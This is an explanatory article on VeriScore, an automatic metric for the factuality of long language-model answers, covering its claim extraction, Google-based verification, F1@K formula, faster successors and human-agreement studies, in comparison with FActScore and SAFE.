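# VeriScore: measuring the factuality of long answers by checking only verifiable claims

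## Why did long-form factuality need another metric?

VeriScore is an automatic metric for the factuality of long answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It lists the statements in an answer that a person could check, looks each one up on Google, and combines the results into one score. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) proposed it in *VERISCORE* as a successor to two similar metrics, FActScore and SAFE, which they argued suit only dense, formulaic text such as biographies.

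A short answer, such as the name of Australia's capital, is easy to grade as right or wrong. Long answers usually mix true and false claims. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model explains that beetroot is red because of betacyanin, that betacyanins are a type of anthocyanin, and that anthocyanins are water-soluble pigments common in fruits and vegetables. The second claim is false, because betacyanins belong to a different family of pigments, the betalains. A single grade for the whole answer would miss either the error or the true claims.

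Even a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT did so, and that a sentence carried 4.4 pieces of information on average. Some earlier researchers had added a "partly supported" grade, but people disagree about what deserves it. Others had failed any text with a single error. Under that rule, two biographies that Min and colleagues use as an example both score zero, although one has two thirds of its facts right and the other only a tenth.

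FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all grade a long answer claim by claim, in three stages. First, a language model called the extractor turns the answer into a list of claims, short statements that can be checked one at a time. A retrieval step then fetches evidence for each claim from Wikipedia or a web search. Finally, a verifier, usually also a language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The simplest score is precision, the share of claims the verifier judges to be supported. The score depends heavily on the extractor, because any statement it misses goes unchecked, and the verifier has to rule on everything it lists, even something that was never a factual claim. The metrics differ mostly in what they think the extractor should list.

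### FActScore

Min and colleagues' unit is the atomic fact, or atomic claim: a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They did not ask whether such a claim is true in general, only whether a chosen source supports it. For an answer *y* and a source *C*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (number of atomic claims in *y* that *C* supports) / (number of atomic claims in *y*)

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Refusals drop out of the average.

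Min and colleagues stated the formula's three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this pairing nearly meets these conditions. Biographies consist largely of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers people well. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to correct the claim lists and check every claim. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

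That work cost about $4 per biography, since each one contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system. So Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which InstructGPT splits the text into claims and another model judges each claim against passages from Wikipedia. For each of the three systems, the best variant's score was within two points of the human score. Later researchers adopted this automatic version, and SAFE and VeriScore were designed to improve on it.

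One of FActScore's two relevant weaknesses is that it checks claims against a single source, the Wikipedia page of the person or thing the answer is about. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects the claim because Flaherty's page does not support it, although the film's own page does. When Zhao and colleagues had people check 786 claims from biographies using the whole internet, FActScore agreed with the majority verdict on only 70% of them.

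The other weakness is that precision doesn't measure how much an answer covers. Huang and Chen (2024) point out in *FactAlign* that a model could score very high by writing only the statement it is most confident in. Min and colleagues knew this and left recall to future work. In their own comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about the same on precision, although GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined to answer less often.

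### SAFE

Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues took on both problems in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their metric, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), replaces Wikipedia with Google Search, and they applied it to prompts on 38 topics. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a study that runs SAFE next to three other metrics, describes how it proceeds:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims.
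2. It revises each claim so that the claim makes sense alone, replacing pronouns and vague references with names.
3. A relevance check removes claims that have nothing to do with the prompt.
4. For each remaining claim, the model runs up to five rounds of Google searches and then gives a verdict.

Claims that SAFE judges irrelevant leave the calculation altogether. They neither raise the score nor lower it.

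Wei and colleagues justified the relevance check with the example of a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and says in its answer that the Nile is in Egypt. A search would confirm that statement, but it doesn't help the person who asked. Giving credit for true but irrelevant statements would reward padding, so a metric should give them none.

SAFE adds recall so that a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. Its score, F1@K, is based on the number of facts, K, that a reader is assumed to want, and it penalizes answers that supply fewer. Recall also makes the relevance check more important, because without that check a model could raise its score by adding true statements of any kind.

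The change of source improved agreement with human judgments on biographies. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, SAFE matched the human majority on 84% of claims, far more than FActScore did.

### The objections

Song and colleagues mainly object that both metrics treat every statement as verifiable. The beetroot answer goes on to compare the pigment to a superhero's cape that makes the vegetable stand out. SAFE extracts the claim "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" from this, along with the claim that betacyanin is a "special helper". No search result can confirm or refute a simile, and a verifier that finds no support will count it against the model.

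The effect on a score can be large. The answer contains four checkable claims, three of them true, so its precision is 75%. If the cape and the helper are also counted as claims and the search finds nothing for either, precision falls to 50%. The model has made no further mistake; it wrote in a friendly style because it was asked to explain the matter as if to a five-year-old. Biographies contain little of this kind of writing, so the problem stayed small while biographies were the test. Min and colleagues had themselves warned that FActScore does not apply where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable.

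Others who used SAFE had the same problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, adds a filter before SAFE that keeps only statements a Google search could verify.

Song and colleagues also doubted that claims can always be atomic. Their example is the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment is for clear cases of serious misconduct, not political disagreements. If the statement is split, one piece is that Johnson was impeached, which is easy to verify, and another is that impeachment should be for serious misconduct, which is an opinion. Neither piece includes the historical claim that Johnson's impeachment set the precedent, so a verifier could approve every piece without checking that claim.

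Later evidence supports this, though the sample is small. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators review 451 claims that SAFE's extractor had drawn from answers to 14 real user prompts. They judged 12.68% of the claims incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. The extracted claim left out the condition, which turned a hypothetical into a forecast. The annotators also found an average of 1.24 relations per response, such as one event causing another, that none of the extracted claims captured.

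FActScore also leaves pronouns unresolved, because its extractor works on each sentence without the surrounding ones. A biography of Flaherty, for example, yields the claim "His notable film credits include The Game." This does limited harm in FActScore, where the verifier is already given the subject of the biography and can consult the right Wikipedia article. But the sentence is useless as a Google query, so SAFE needs its revision step.

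Song and colleagues thought SAFE's remedy was clumsy. It reuses FActScore's extraction prompt with only a brief task description added in front, so the instructions still center on biographies. It then revises each claim with a separate model call and checks relevance in a further step. They estimated that 100 claims take 35 minutes with GPT-4 if nothing runs in parallel, and that the fixed wording of the two extra prompts alone costs about $1.70. Zhao and colleagues found that the full SAFE pipeline took 28 minutes and cost 49 cents per response, compared with 40 seconds and two cents for FActScore. VeriScore is quicker but still slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a later attempt to speed it up, reports that VeriScore needs about 60 model and search calls and 100 seconds for a typical response.

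There was also little evidence that SAFE works outside biography. Wei and colleagues had applied it to 38 topics but, as Song and colleagues point out, had measured its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies. Even among those topics, six consisted mostly of "Who is" questions.

The most specific criticism concerned SAFE's relevance check. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. The rest were tautologies ("Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace") or not claims at all, and a better extractor would not have listed them. Song and colleagues added that they had not seen model responses go off topic in the way the Nile example supposes.

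These percentages come from about 23 removed claims, and the relevance of some is debatable. One question asked how the most beautifully decorated castles once looked inside, and whether a few were especially beautiful. The answer named Castello Maniace in Sicily, and SAFE discarded the claim that it was built from 1232 to 1239. Song and colleagues count the claim as relevant because the castle is one answer to the question, but a reader who wanted to know about furnishings might find the date irrelevant.

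The argument that models stay on topic has held up less well. Zhao and colleagues agreed with it in 2025 and left a relevance check out of their own metric. But Min and colleagues' annotators had already marked between 8% and 15% of the facts in the biographies they checked as irrelevant. Some of these depended on an earlier error, but PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) that about two fifths of the long responses they scored contained filler claims, which are supported but do not answer the prompt. They used a language model to identify the filler, but by their own labels, only 55% of the claims it removed were filler. It seems that a metric does need to deal with irrelevant truths, as Wei and colleagues argued, but that language models do this badly,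 as Song and colleagues argued.

### VeriScore

Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer, all of UMass Amherst, released VeriScore as a preprint in June 2024. It appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP 2024, a companion volume to a major language-processing conference. Iyyer had also co-authored FActScore, which VeriScore criticizes.

Song and colleagues kept the three stages, along with Google Search and SAFE's F1@K, and mainly changed how claims are extracted. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, roughly those that describe one event or state in enough detail to check, and skips opinions, advice, similes and fiction. It can leave a claim long when splitting it would destroy the meaning. It also processes each sentence together with its neighbors, so it can put in the right names from the start, which makes SAFE's revision step unnecessary. Human raters preferred the resulting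 lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. Each claim then serves as its own search query, replacing SAFE's repeated rounds of searching. VeriScore also drops the relevance check, so a true sentence about the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower earns full credit.

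## How does VeriScore turn a response into a score?

### Extraction

VeriScore's extractor goes through an answer one sentence at a time and either lists the verifiable claims in each sentence or reports that there are none. Song and colleagues based their definition of a verifiable claim on linguistic theories of events and states. An event is a change of state, as in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." A state is a condition that holds, as in "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA." A verifiable claim describes one event or one state and includes every detail needed to identify what it refers to, such as a time, a place or a relative clause. A person must also be able to check it against a reliable outside source such as Wikipedia.

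The definition excludes stories, personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. VeriScore therefore extracts no claim from the comparison to a superhero's cape in the beetroot answer.

Song and colleagues put these rules into prompts with worked examples, ten for answers to questions and 13 for other texts. In one example, a writer quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett's remark that "you can't get your youth back" and adds that NBA history might have been different if he had used his talents elsewhere. The correct output is a single claim, that Garnett said those words, because the rest is hypothetical. In another example, a sentence about the sweet potato's "large, starchy, sweet-tasting tuberous roots" and their use as a vegetable produces five claims, one for each of the four adjectives and one for the use.

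VeriScore prompts its extractor to list as many fine-grained facts as possible, each in one sentence with at most one embedded clause. Song and colleagues concede that their definition of a claim is only a working one and doesn't always settle where one claim ends. Their example is the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. This could be a single state, or one event and two states. The choice affects the score because precision and recall both depend on how many claims the extractor lists.

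The extractor also receives up to three sentences before the current one and one sentence after it, so that it can fill in missing names, times and places. Markers surround the current sentence. When the text answers a question, VeriScore puts the question before this window, since answers often omit what the question already mentioned. For other texts, it adds the first sentence of the paragraph if the paragraph has more than five sentences.

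### Retrieval and verification

VeriScore searches Google for each claim, exactly as the extractor wrote it, through Serper, a commercial service that returns search results to programs. It collects the title, snippet and link of up to ten results but does not open the pages, so it can miss evidence. For the claim "Google Angular supports dependency injection", no snippet mentioned that Google maintains Angular, a programming framework, but a notice at the bottom of one page did. Fetching more than ten results would probably add little. When Song and colleagues had people go through the results, the top one supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time and the last one only 13.3%.

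The verifier then compares the claim with the results part by part. The NVIDIA claim has three parts: that Huang founded the company, that this was in 1993, and that it was in California. Song and colleagues define four possible outcomes:

- The claim is supported if some result supports each part and no result contradicts any part.
- It is contradicted if some result contradicts a part and no result supports that part.
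- It is inconclusive if no result either supports or contradicts some part.
- It is also inconclusive if one result supports a part and another contradicts the same part.

If the results confirm that Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 but don't mention California, the whole claim is inconclusive. A claim fits two of the definitions if the results contradict its date and don't mention its place. Under the verifier's prompt, a claim is also inconclusive if it has no clear referent, such as one about "Emily" or "a book". The prompt also includes an instruction to consider whether each link leads to a trustworthy source.

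The final metric has only two verdicts, "supported" and "unsupported". Song and colleagues merged the other three groups into "unsupported" because direct contradictions were so rare. When three annotators sorted 320 claims into the four groups, they found 176 supported, nine contradicted, 128 with missing evidence, and seven with conflicting evidence. Merging the groups makes the verifier's task simpler, but an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. The search had found clear evidence against only 6% of the 144 claims in that sample that would count as unsupported.

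### The formula

Let |*C*| be the number of claims extracted from an answer and *S* the number of them that are supported. Then

*P* = *S* / |*C*|

*R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. A model's VeriScore in a domain is the average of F1@K over its answers there. An answer without any supported claims scores zero, so a refusal counts the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. FActScore, by contrast, leaves refusals out of its average.

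Nobody knows how many facts a complete answer to an open question should contain, so Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims extracted per answer, across all the compared models' answers in a domain. This gave 21 for questions from two Reddit forums, ELI5 ("explain like I'm five") and AskHistorians, and 11 for ShareGPT, a collection of prompts that people had given to ChatGPT. Recall counts only supported claims, so an answer with exactly *K* claims gets full recall only if all of them are supported.

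Three invented answers to an ELI5 question show how the parts combine:

| Supported claims | Extracted claims | Precision | Recall (*K* = 21) | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The short answer, which has no errors, ranks last. The longest answer ranks first, even though it contains 16 unsupported claims and the 20-claim answer contains only five.

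When *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (|*C*| + *K*). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the 20-claim answer, that threshold is about 37%, so a model could raise its expected score by adding guesses that are probably unsupported. Once *S* reaches *K*, recall cannot rise, and another claim helps only if it is at least about as likely to be supported as the claims already there.

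The formula for *S* in the first preprint contains an extra factor of 1/|*C*|, which the version published at EMNLP omits. If applied as written, the preprint's formula would make *S* a share instead of a count, and the precision of the 20-claim answer would be 0.04 instead of 0.75.

### The open-weight version

Song and colleagues first built VeriScore by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Scoring 400 answers this way cost $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, which is not much less than the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues had paid for checking by hand. Song's team therefore used the OpenAI models' output to train two small open-weight models that can run on a single graphics card, so the only fees are for the searches.

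To train the extractor, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 list the claims in a mix of existing texts and new answers from 12 models. After filtering, this produced 99,592 examples, each pairing a marked sentence in its context with GPT-4's claims from that sentence. In almost a third of them, the correct output was that the sentence had no verifiable claim. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on 95% of the examples and kept Mistral, which did better. Unlike GPT-4, the trained extractor receives the whole prompt and answer instead of a window of a few sentences, but it still handles one sentence per call.

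The verifier is a version of Llama-3-8B trained on 85% of a set of 13,403 examples. Each example consists of a claim, its search results and a verdict from GPT-4o, which chose between supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged the last two into "unsupported". Since three quarters of the verdicts were "supported", they included each unsupported example three times to roughly balance the two groups. They judged that both small models performed close to the prompted originals.

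The open-weight version saves money but is slow. With one graphics card and no parallel processing, extracting the claims from 400 GPT-4o answers took about four hours, or 36 seconds per answer. The answers averaged 40 sentences, each of which needed its own call. Verification took about two more hours per 10,000 claims.

### Faster versions

Much of the delay comes from processing items one at a time, though the extractor could handle many sentences at once, and searches and verdicts could also run in parallel within their stages. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) wanted to use VeriScore as a training signal, which requires scores within seconds. They sent each stage's requests all at once to multiple copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open-weight model. This cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. They kept the original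 VeriScore for their final evaluation, partly to check that their model hadn't just adapted to the judge used in training.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a different training signal, reports a similar gain, from 234.5 seconds in sequence to 10.9 in parallel. Whether run in sequence or in parallel, VeriScore needed about 33 searches per answer and fed its models more than 330,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about six times as many as FActScore.

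#### VeriFastScore

For a typical answer, VeriScore makes roughly 60 calls. It makes one extraction call for each of 14 sentences, then one search and one verification call for each of 23 claims. *VeriFastScore*, by Rishanth Rajendhran, Iyyer and colleagues, replaces the 37 extraction and verification calls with a single model call. It uses each sentence unchanged as a search query, because no claims have been extracted yet, and combines all the snippets into one block of about 4,000 tokens. A version of Llama-3.1-8B then takes the answer and this block and outputs every claim with its verdict.

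Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model on about 8,900 answers that VeriScore had already processed. Prompting alone did not work. Given three examples, GPT-4o found no claims in about 29% of the answers, and its scores correlated only weakly with VeriScore's (0.33).

Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but their table of mean times suggests it is about 4.5 times as fast. VeriScore took 21.4 seconds for searching and 83.0 for the models, a total of 104.4. VeriFastScore took 13.5 and 9.5, a total of 23.0. Averaging the speedups for individual answers could produce a higher number, but they don't explain the difference.

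VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for models' averages. It matched VeriScore less well on individual claims, reproducing 66% with the same verdict and 17.6% with the opposite one, and missing 15%. Such differences partly cancel out in an average, so VeriFastScore is better suited to comparing models than to finding errors in a particular answer.

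VeriFastScore also uses a different formula. As printed, its recall is |*C*| / *K*, capped at 1, so unsupported claims count toward it. This would raise the invented answer with 15 of 20 claims supported from 0.73 to 0.84 and leave the one with 24 of 40 at 0.75, reversing their order. Scores from the two metrics therefore can't be ranked together unless they are recomputed with one formula.

VeriFastScore learned from VeriScore's verdicts, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Rajendhran therefore reviewed 401 of VeriFastScore's claims, from 21 answers. None was invented, but the model left out claims in 29% of the answers. In half of those, it covered only the last few sentences. About 10% of the claims lacked a detail needed to check them, such as a name or a date. The verdict was wrong for 8.5% of the claims, and in three quarters of these errors the model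 accepted a claim that the evidence did not support. The sample is small, and Rajendhran is the paper's first author.

#### EAVer

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run the whole check as an agent. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it judges the claims without searching. Otherwise it makes one search for the group, summarizes the results in a short memo, and uses the memo to judge all the group's claims.

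Zheng and colleagues trained several small models to follow this procedure. They first gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the correct claims and verdicts and had it demonstrate complete checks without revealing that it knew the answers. They then trained the small models on the 1,447 demonstrations that passed their quality checks. An optional second stage of training used 794 pairs of checks, in which one check differed from the other only in having corrected verdicts.

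The table compares the two older methods with the version based on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, without its second stage. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The false-support rate is the share of unsupported claims that a method accepts as supported. Each of these cells gives the result on VeriFastScore's test set and then on FaStFact-Bench, a separate set that people annotated.

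| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | False-support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4 / 60.9 | 55.5% / 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 / 65.0 | 38.3% / 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 / 74.1 | 41.6% / 35.9% |

EAVer has the best macro-F1 on both sets and needs about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore. But it labels more than a third of the unsupported claims as supported, and on VeriFastScore's test set it makes this error more often than VeriFastScore does.

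The results on FaStFact-Bench are more informative, because the verdicts in VeriFastScore's test set came from VeriScore itself. This also makes VeriScore's low result on that test set surprising. When Zheng and colleagues ran VeriScore with GPT-4.1, its verdicts often differed from its earlier ones. VeriScore's results therefore seem to depend a good deal on the models and search results it uses.

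EAVer also finds the annotated claims more reliably than the other methods, but its prompt includes the approximate number of claims in the answer, which a user would not normally know. And it changes what "supported" means, because it sometimes relies on what a small model learned in training instead of the search results VeriScore uses. On VeriFastScore's test set, EAVer's verdicts were correct for 85.1% of the claims it had marked as high-confidence, 67.3% of the medium ones and 80.4% of the low ones.

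## Do its claims and verdicts match human judgement?

A VeriScore can mislead if the extractor lists the wrong claims or the verifier misjudges them. According to most of the human checks, the claims VeriScore extracts are usually real claims, and the ones it accepts usually have evidence behind them, but it misses many checkable statements and rejects many claims it should accept.

### Comparison with SAFE's claims

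Song and colleagues tested the extractor by comparing its claims with SAFE's. They drew 15 texts from each of eight sources, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, stories and biographies. They ran both methods with GPT-4 on half of the texts and with Claude 3 on the other half. Three freelance annotators then saw the two lists for each text in random order and chose the one that better covered the verifiable content and included less unverifiable content. In 360 judgements, the annotators preferred SAFE's list only 26 times, and found the choice difficult in 19 of those cases.

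All three annotators agreed on 99 of the 120 texts, and Song and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, and values above 0.6 are conventionally considered substantial agreement. On average, a pair of annotators agreed on 88% of the texts. Since the order of the lists was random, two people who blindly picked "list 1" or "list 2" would agree half the time, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.77.

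If the choices are labeled by method instead, kappa falls to about 0.13, because VeriScore won so often that chance agreement is about 87%. The annotators agreed that VeriScore's lists were generally better, but not on which texts were the exceptions. Even so, the counts imply that VeriScore's list won the majority vote on at least 115 of the 120 texts.

The annotators' comments matched Song and colleagues' objections to SAFE. SAFE extracted opinions and personal experiences ("I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV") and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". It also split one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so the statement would count four times.

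The comparison has several limits. Song and colleagues cut each text to about 300 words, so they did not test the extractors on very long answers. To save time and money, they left out SAFE's relevance check, which would have removed some of the tautologies and non-claims that the annotators disliked. Their instructions to the annotators also favored leaving out unverifiable content, which they had designed VeriScore to do.

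The researchers also counted the claims per sentence in GPT-4's responses to 200 prompts from each of eight domains. The extractor found 0.03 claims per sentence in stories, 0.92 in ShareGPT answers, 1.71 in ELI5 answers and 2.31 in continuations of recent non-fiction books. It clearly distinguishes fiction from factual writing, though not perfectly. Of the few claims it extracted from stories, 17% of those from the small model Gemma and 29% of those from GPT-4o were unverifiable.

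The open-weight extractor performs nearly as well as GPT-4. The two models produced identical output for 131 of 300 test sentences. Song and Kim compared the other 169 pairs themselves and chose GPT-4's version slightly more often, although they agreed on only 106 pairs. The smaller model sometimes dropped an important word, such as "summarily" from a claim about laying off workers. It also sometimes wrote one claim where GPT-4 wrote two.

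VeriScore still extracts some text that isn't a claim. Two researchers from Amatya and colleagues' study reviewed 300 of its extracted claims, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. In another biography, it counted the statement that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader twice, the second time with "an" instead of "a".

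### Missed claims

A preference between two lists does not show how much both leave out. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), of Microsoft Research, measured such omissions directly in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They were testing their own extractor, Claimify, against several others, including VeriScore's prompt.

Metropolitansky and Larson used 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Three annotators, including one of the two researchers, marked which sentences contained a factual claim, and 63% did. Metropolitansky and Larson then ran every extractor with GPT-4o. They also used GPT-4o to divide each sentence into separate details and check which ones the extracted claims covered. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains the verifiable numbers of stars and stripes, and the unverifiable detail that the flag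 is iconic. The two researchers reviewed a sample of 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's coverage labels.

| Extractor | Verifiable sentences found | Verifiable details found | Unverifiable sentences skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 87.6% | 88.3% |

The last column supports Song and colleagues' main criticism of SAFE, which extracted claims from almost every unverifiable sentence. But VeriScore missed about a third of the verifiable sentences and almost half of the verifiable details. Of the claims it did list, 99.2% followed from the source, compared with 99.0% for Claimify and 96.6% for SAFE.

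These omissions don't necessarily distort a comparison between models. *K* is a median count of extracted claims, so recall hardly changes if the extractor misses the same share of every model's claims. Precision doesn't change if the missed claims are true as often as the extracted ones. The coverage figures don't show whether either condition holds, and an error in a skipped sentence doesn't lower a model's score.

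Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether claims lacked context that mattered. Suppose John Smith says in a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulation in other fields. To detect such problems, they wrote a fuller version of each claim, with as much context as possible, and compared the verdicts on the two versions. With Google as the search engine, missing context led to a conflicting verdict for about 12% of VeriScore's claims. For another 10%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the original did not support the fuller version. SAFE had about as many such problems, and Claimify only slightly fewer.

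Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, tested the full VeriScore pipeline on sentences from long answers, with labels mostly based on human fact-checks. Their own method, ElementCheck, judges simple sentences whole and breaks up only the complicated ones. They ran VeriScore with five language models. On average across three benchmarks, the share of sentences that received a verdict ranged from 56% with GPT-5.1 to 88% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The difference between these two models came entirely from two sets of scientific answers. In one of these sets, about catalysts, only 25% of the sentences received a verdict with GPT-5.1.

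Actual coverage may be somewhat higher than these figures. Wang and colleagues matched VeriScore's claims to sentences by similarity, and a short claim from a long sentence could fall below their threshold.

### Verdicts

Song and colleagues tested the verifier on the 320 claims that three annotators had sorted by hand, just over half of them as supported. All three annotators judged the same 50 claims, and each judged another 90 alone. All three agreed on 82% of the shared claims, and two of the three agreed on another 14%, for a kappa of 0.73.

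The nine disagreements show where the task is hard. In one, an annotator wrongly accepted evidence about the critic Guillermo Sucre for a claim about Luis Guillermo Rivera. In another, the claim was that people "can" choose traits such as eye color, but the evidence was only that parents "could" in theory. All three annotators disagreed on a claim about Jessica Barboza's birthplace, probably because several people have that name.

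Song and colleagues then compared four prompted models with the human labels. Each model chose either between "supported" and "unsupported" or among all three labels, in which case the researchers later counted both labels other than "supported" as "unsupported". The table gives the F1 score for each kind of claim, which combines the share of the model's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of such claims it found.

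| Verifier | Supported claims (two / three labels) | Unsupported claims (two / three labels) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.813 / 0.841 | 0.649 / 0.731 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.839 / 0.826 | 0.758 / 0.681 |
| GPT-4 | 0.829 / 0.812 | 0.696 / 0.639 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.817 / 0.807 | 0.686 / 0.680 |

Every model did worse on the unsupported claims. The figures for supported claims are less impressive than they look, because a verifier that accepted everything would score 0.71. Song and colleagues chose GPT-4o with three labels to produce the training data for their open-weight verifier, saying its performance was the most balanced. By these figures, Claude 3 with two labels scored almost the same on supported claims and better on unsupported ones.

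The accuracy of the open-weight verifier, a fine-tuned Llama-3, is unclear. The text of the published paper reports that it has an F1 of 0.841 on the human-labeled claims and cites the table of these results. But the table lists 0.841 as the score for the prompted GPT-4o and has no row for Llama-3.

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) provides some independent evidence. The study presents a method for correcting a model's errors during generation, and it used VeriScore's fine-tuned models. Six annotators classified sentences as factual or nonfactual, searching the web when unsure. Their agreement with VeriScore had a kappa of 0.61 on answers from a standard search-assisted model and 0.65 on answers from the new method. This agreement is respectable, but it rests on only 95 annotations, since the study excluded another 25 in which the annotator could not decide.

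Wang and colleagues' results are less favorable. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported sentences, where guessing would give 50%. VeriScore averaged between 58% and 65%, depending on the model that ran it. Part of the gap between methods arose because they covered different sentences. On 2,468 sentences that VeriScore, ElementCheck and a third method all covered, with GPT-4o-mini running each, VeriScore reached 74.4% and ElementCheck 73.8%, which is not a significant difference. ElementCheck was better only at separating contradicted claims from unresolved ones (57.1% to VeriScore's 51.8%), a distinction that VeriScore's final metric doesn't make.

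### What "unsupported" means

VeriScore judged 32% of the claims "unsupported" in one of the two collections used for *VeriFastScore* and 41% in the other, but these percentages are not error rates.

Song and colleagues examined 80 claims, half of them supported and half not, from GPT-4o's answers to ELI5 questions and its continuations of non-fiction books. The supported claims resembled sentences in an encyclopedia, and the search results often contained the same information in similar words. None of the unsupported claims had direct evidence against it. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, and the researchers searched extensively themselves but found nothing for or against the claim.

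Often the missing evidence concerns a link between two facts. A search can confirm Chuck Norris's karate victory and his reputation, but these facts don't show that the victory solidified the reputation, and the three annotators could not agree on a verdict. Splitting the claim would lose the link, as with Andrew Johnson's impeachment. Such claims are probably more common outside biography. In samples of 200, claims from ELI5 answers averaged 12 words, compared with seven for FActScore's claims from biographies.

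Other claims are too vague or too broad for any snippet to settle. "Martha had passed away" could refer to any Martha, and establishing that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world would take many documents. Sometimes the search results contain the evidence but in different words. VeriScore rejected a claim that placing additional locomotives along a long train spreads the pulling force, although a search result described exactly this, calling the locomotives "DPUs" (distributed power units).

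To see whether a more thorough search would help, Song and colleagues followed up 15 of the claims that annotators had found inconclusive. Two were too vague to check. The full web pages behind the search results confirmed the claim about Google Angular. Further searching found weak evidence against the claim that the chemical reactions inside a battery slow down as it discharges. The other 11 remained unresolved. VeriScore's reliance on snippets instead of full pages is therefore only part of the problem, because even a person with a search engine can't readily settle many of the claims.

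### The 2026 audit

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a more detailed check of the verdicts. They took 300 claims, 50 from each of six models. Of these, 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to other factual prompts. Two of the researchers labeled the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They saw each claim in its original context, along with up to ten search results, and had to rely on that evidence alone.

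VeriScore agreed with the two annotators on 84% of the 203 claims they had labelled the same way (κ = 0.65). The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of claims (κ = 0.50), but comparing the two figures is not quite fair because the 203 claims exclude those the annotators disagreed on. VeriScore agreed with one annotator 80% of the time and with the other 75%. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these percentages are not accuracy rates for ordinary answers.

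The annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the precision VeriScore reports is, if anything, an underestimate. In biographies written by their baseline model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, VeriScore extracted an average of 27.6 claims and accepted 12. If the audit's rates applied to all of these claims, the evidence would support about 17 instead of 12.

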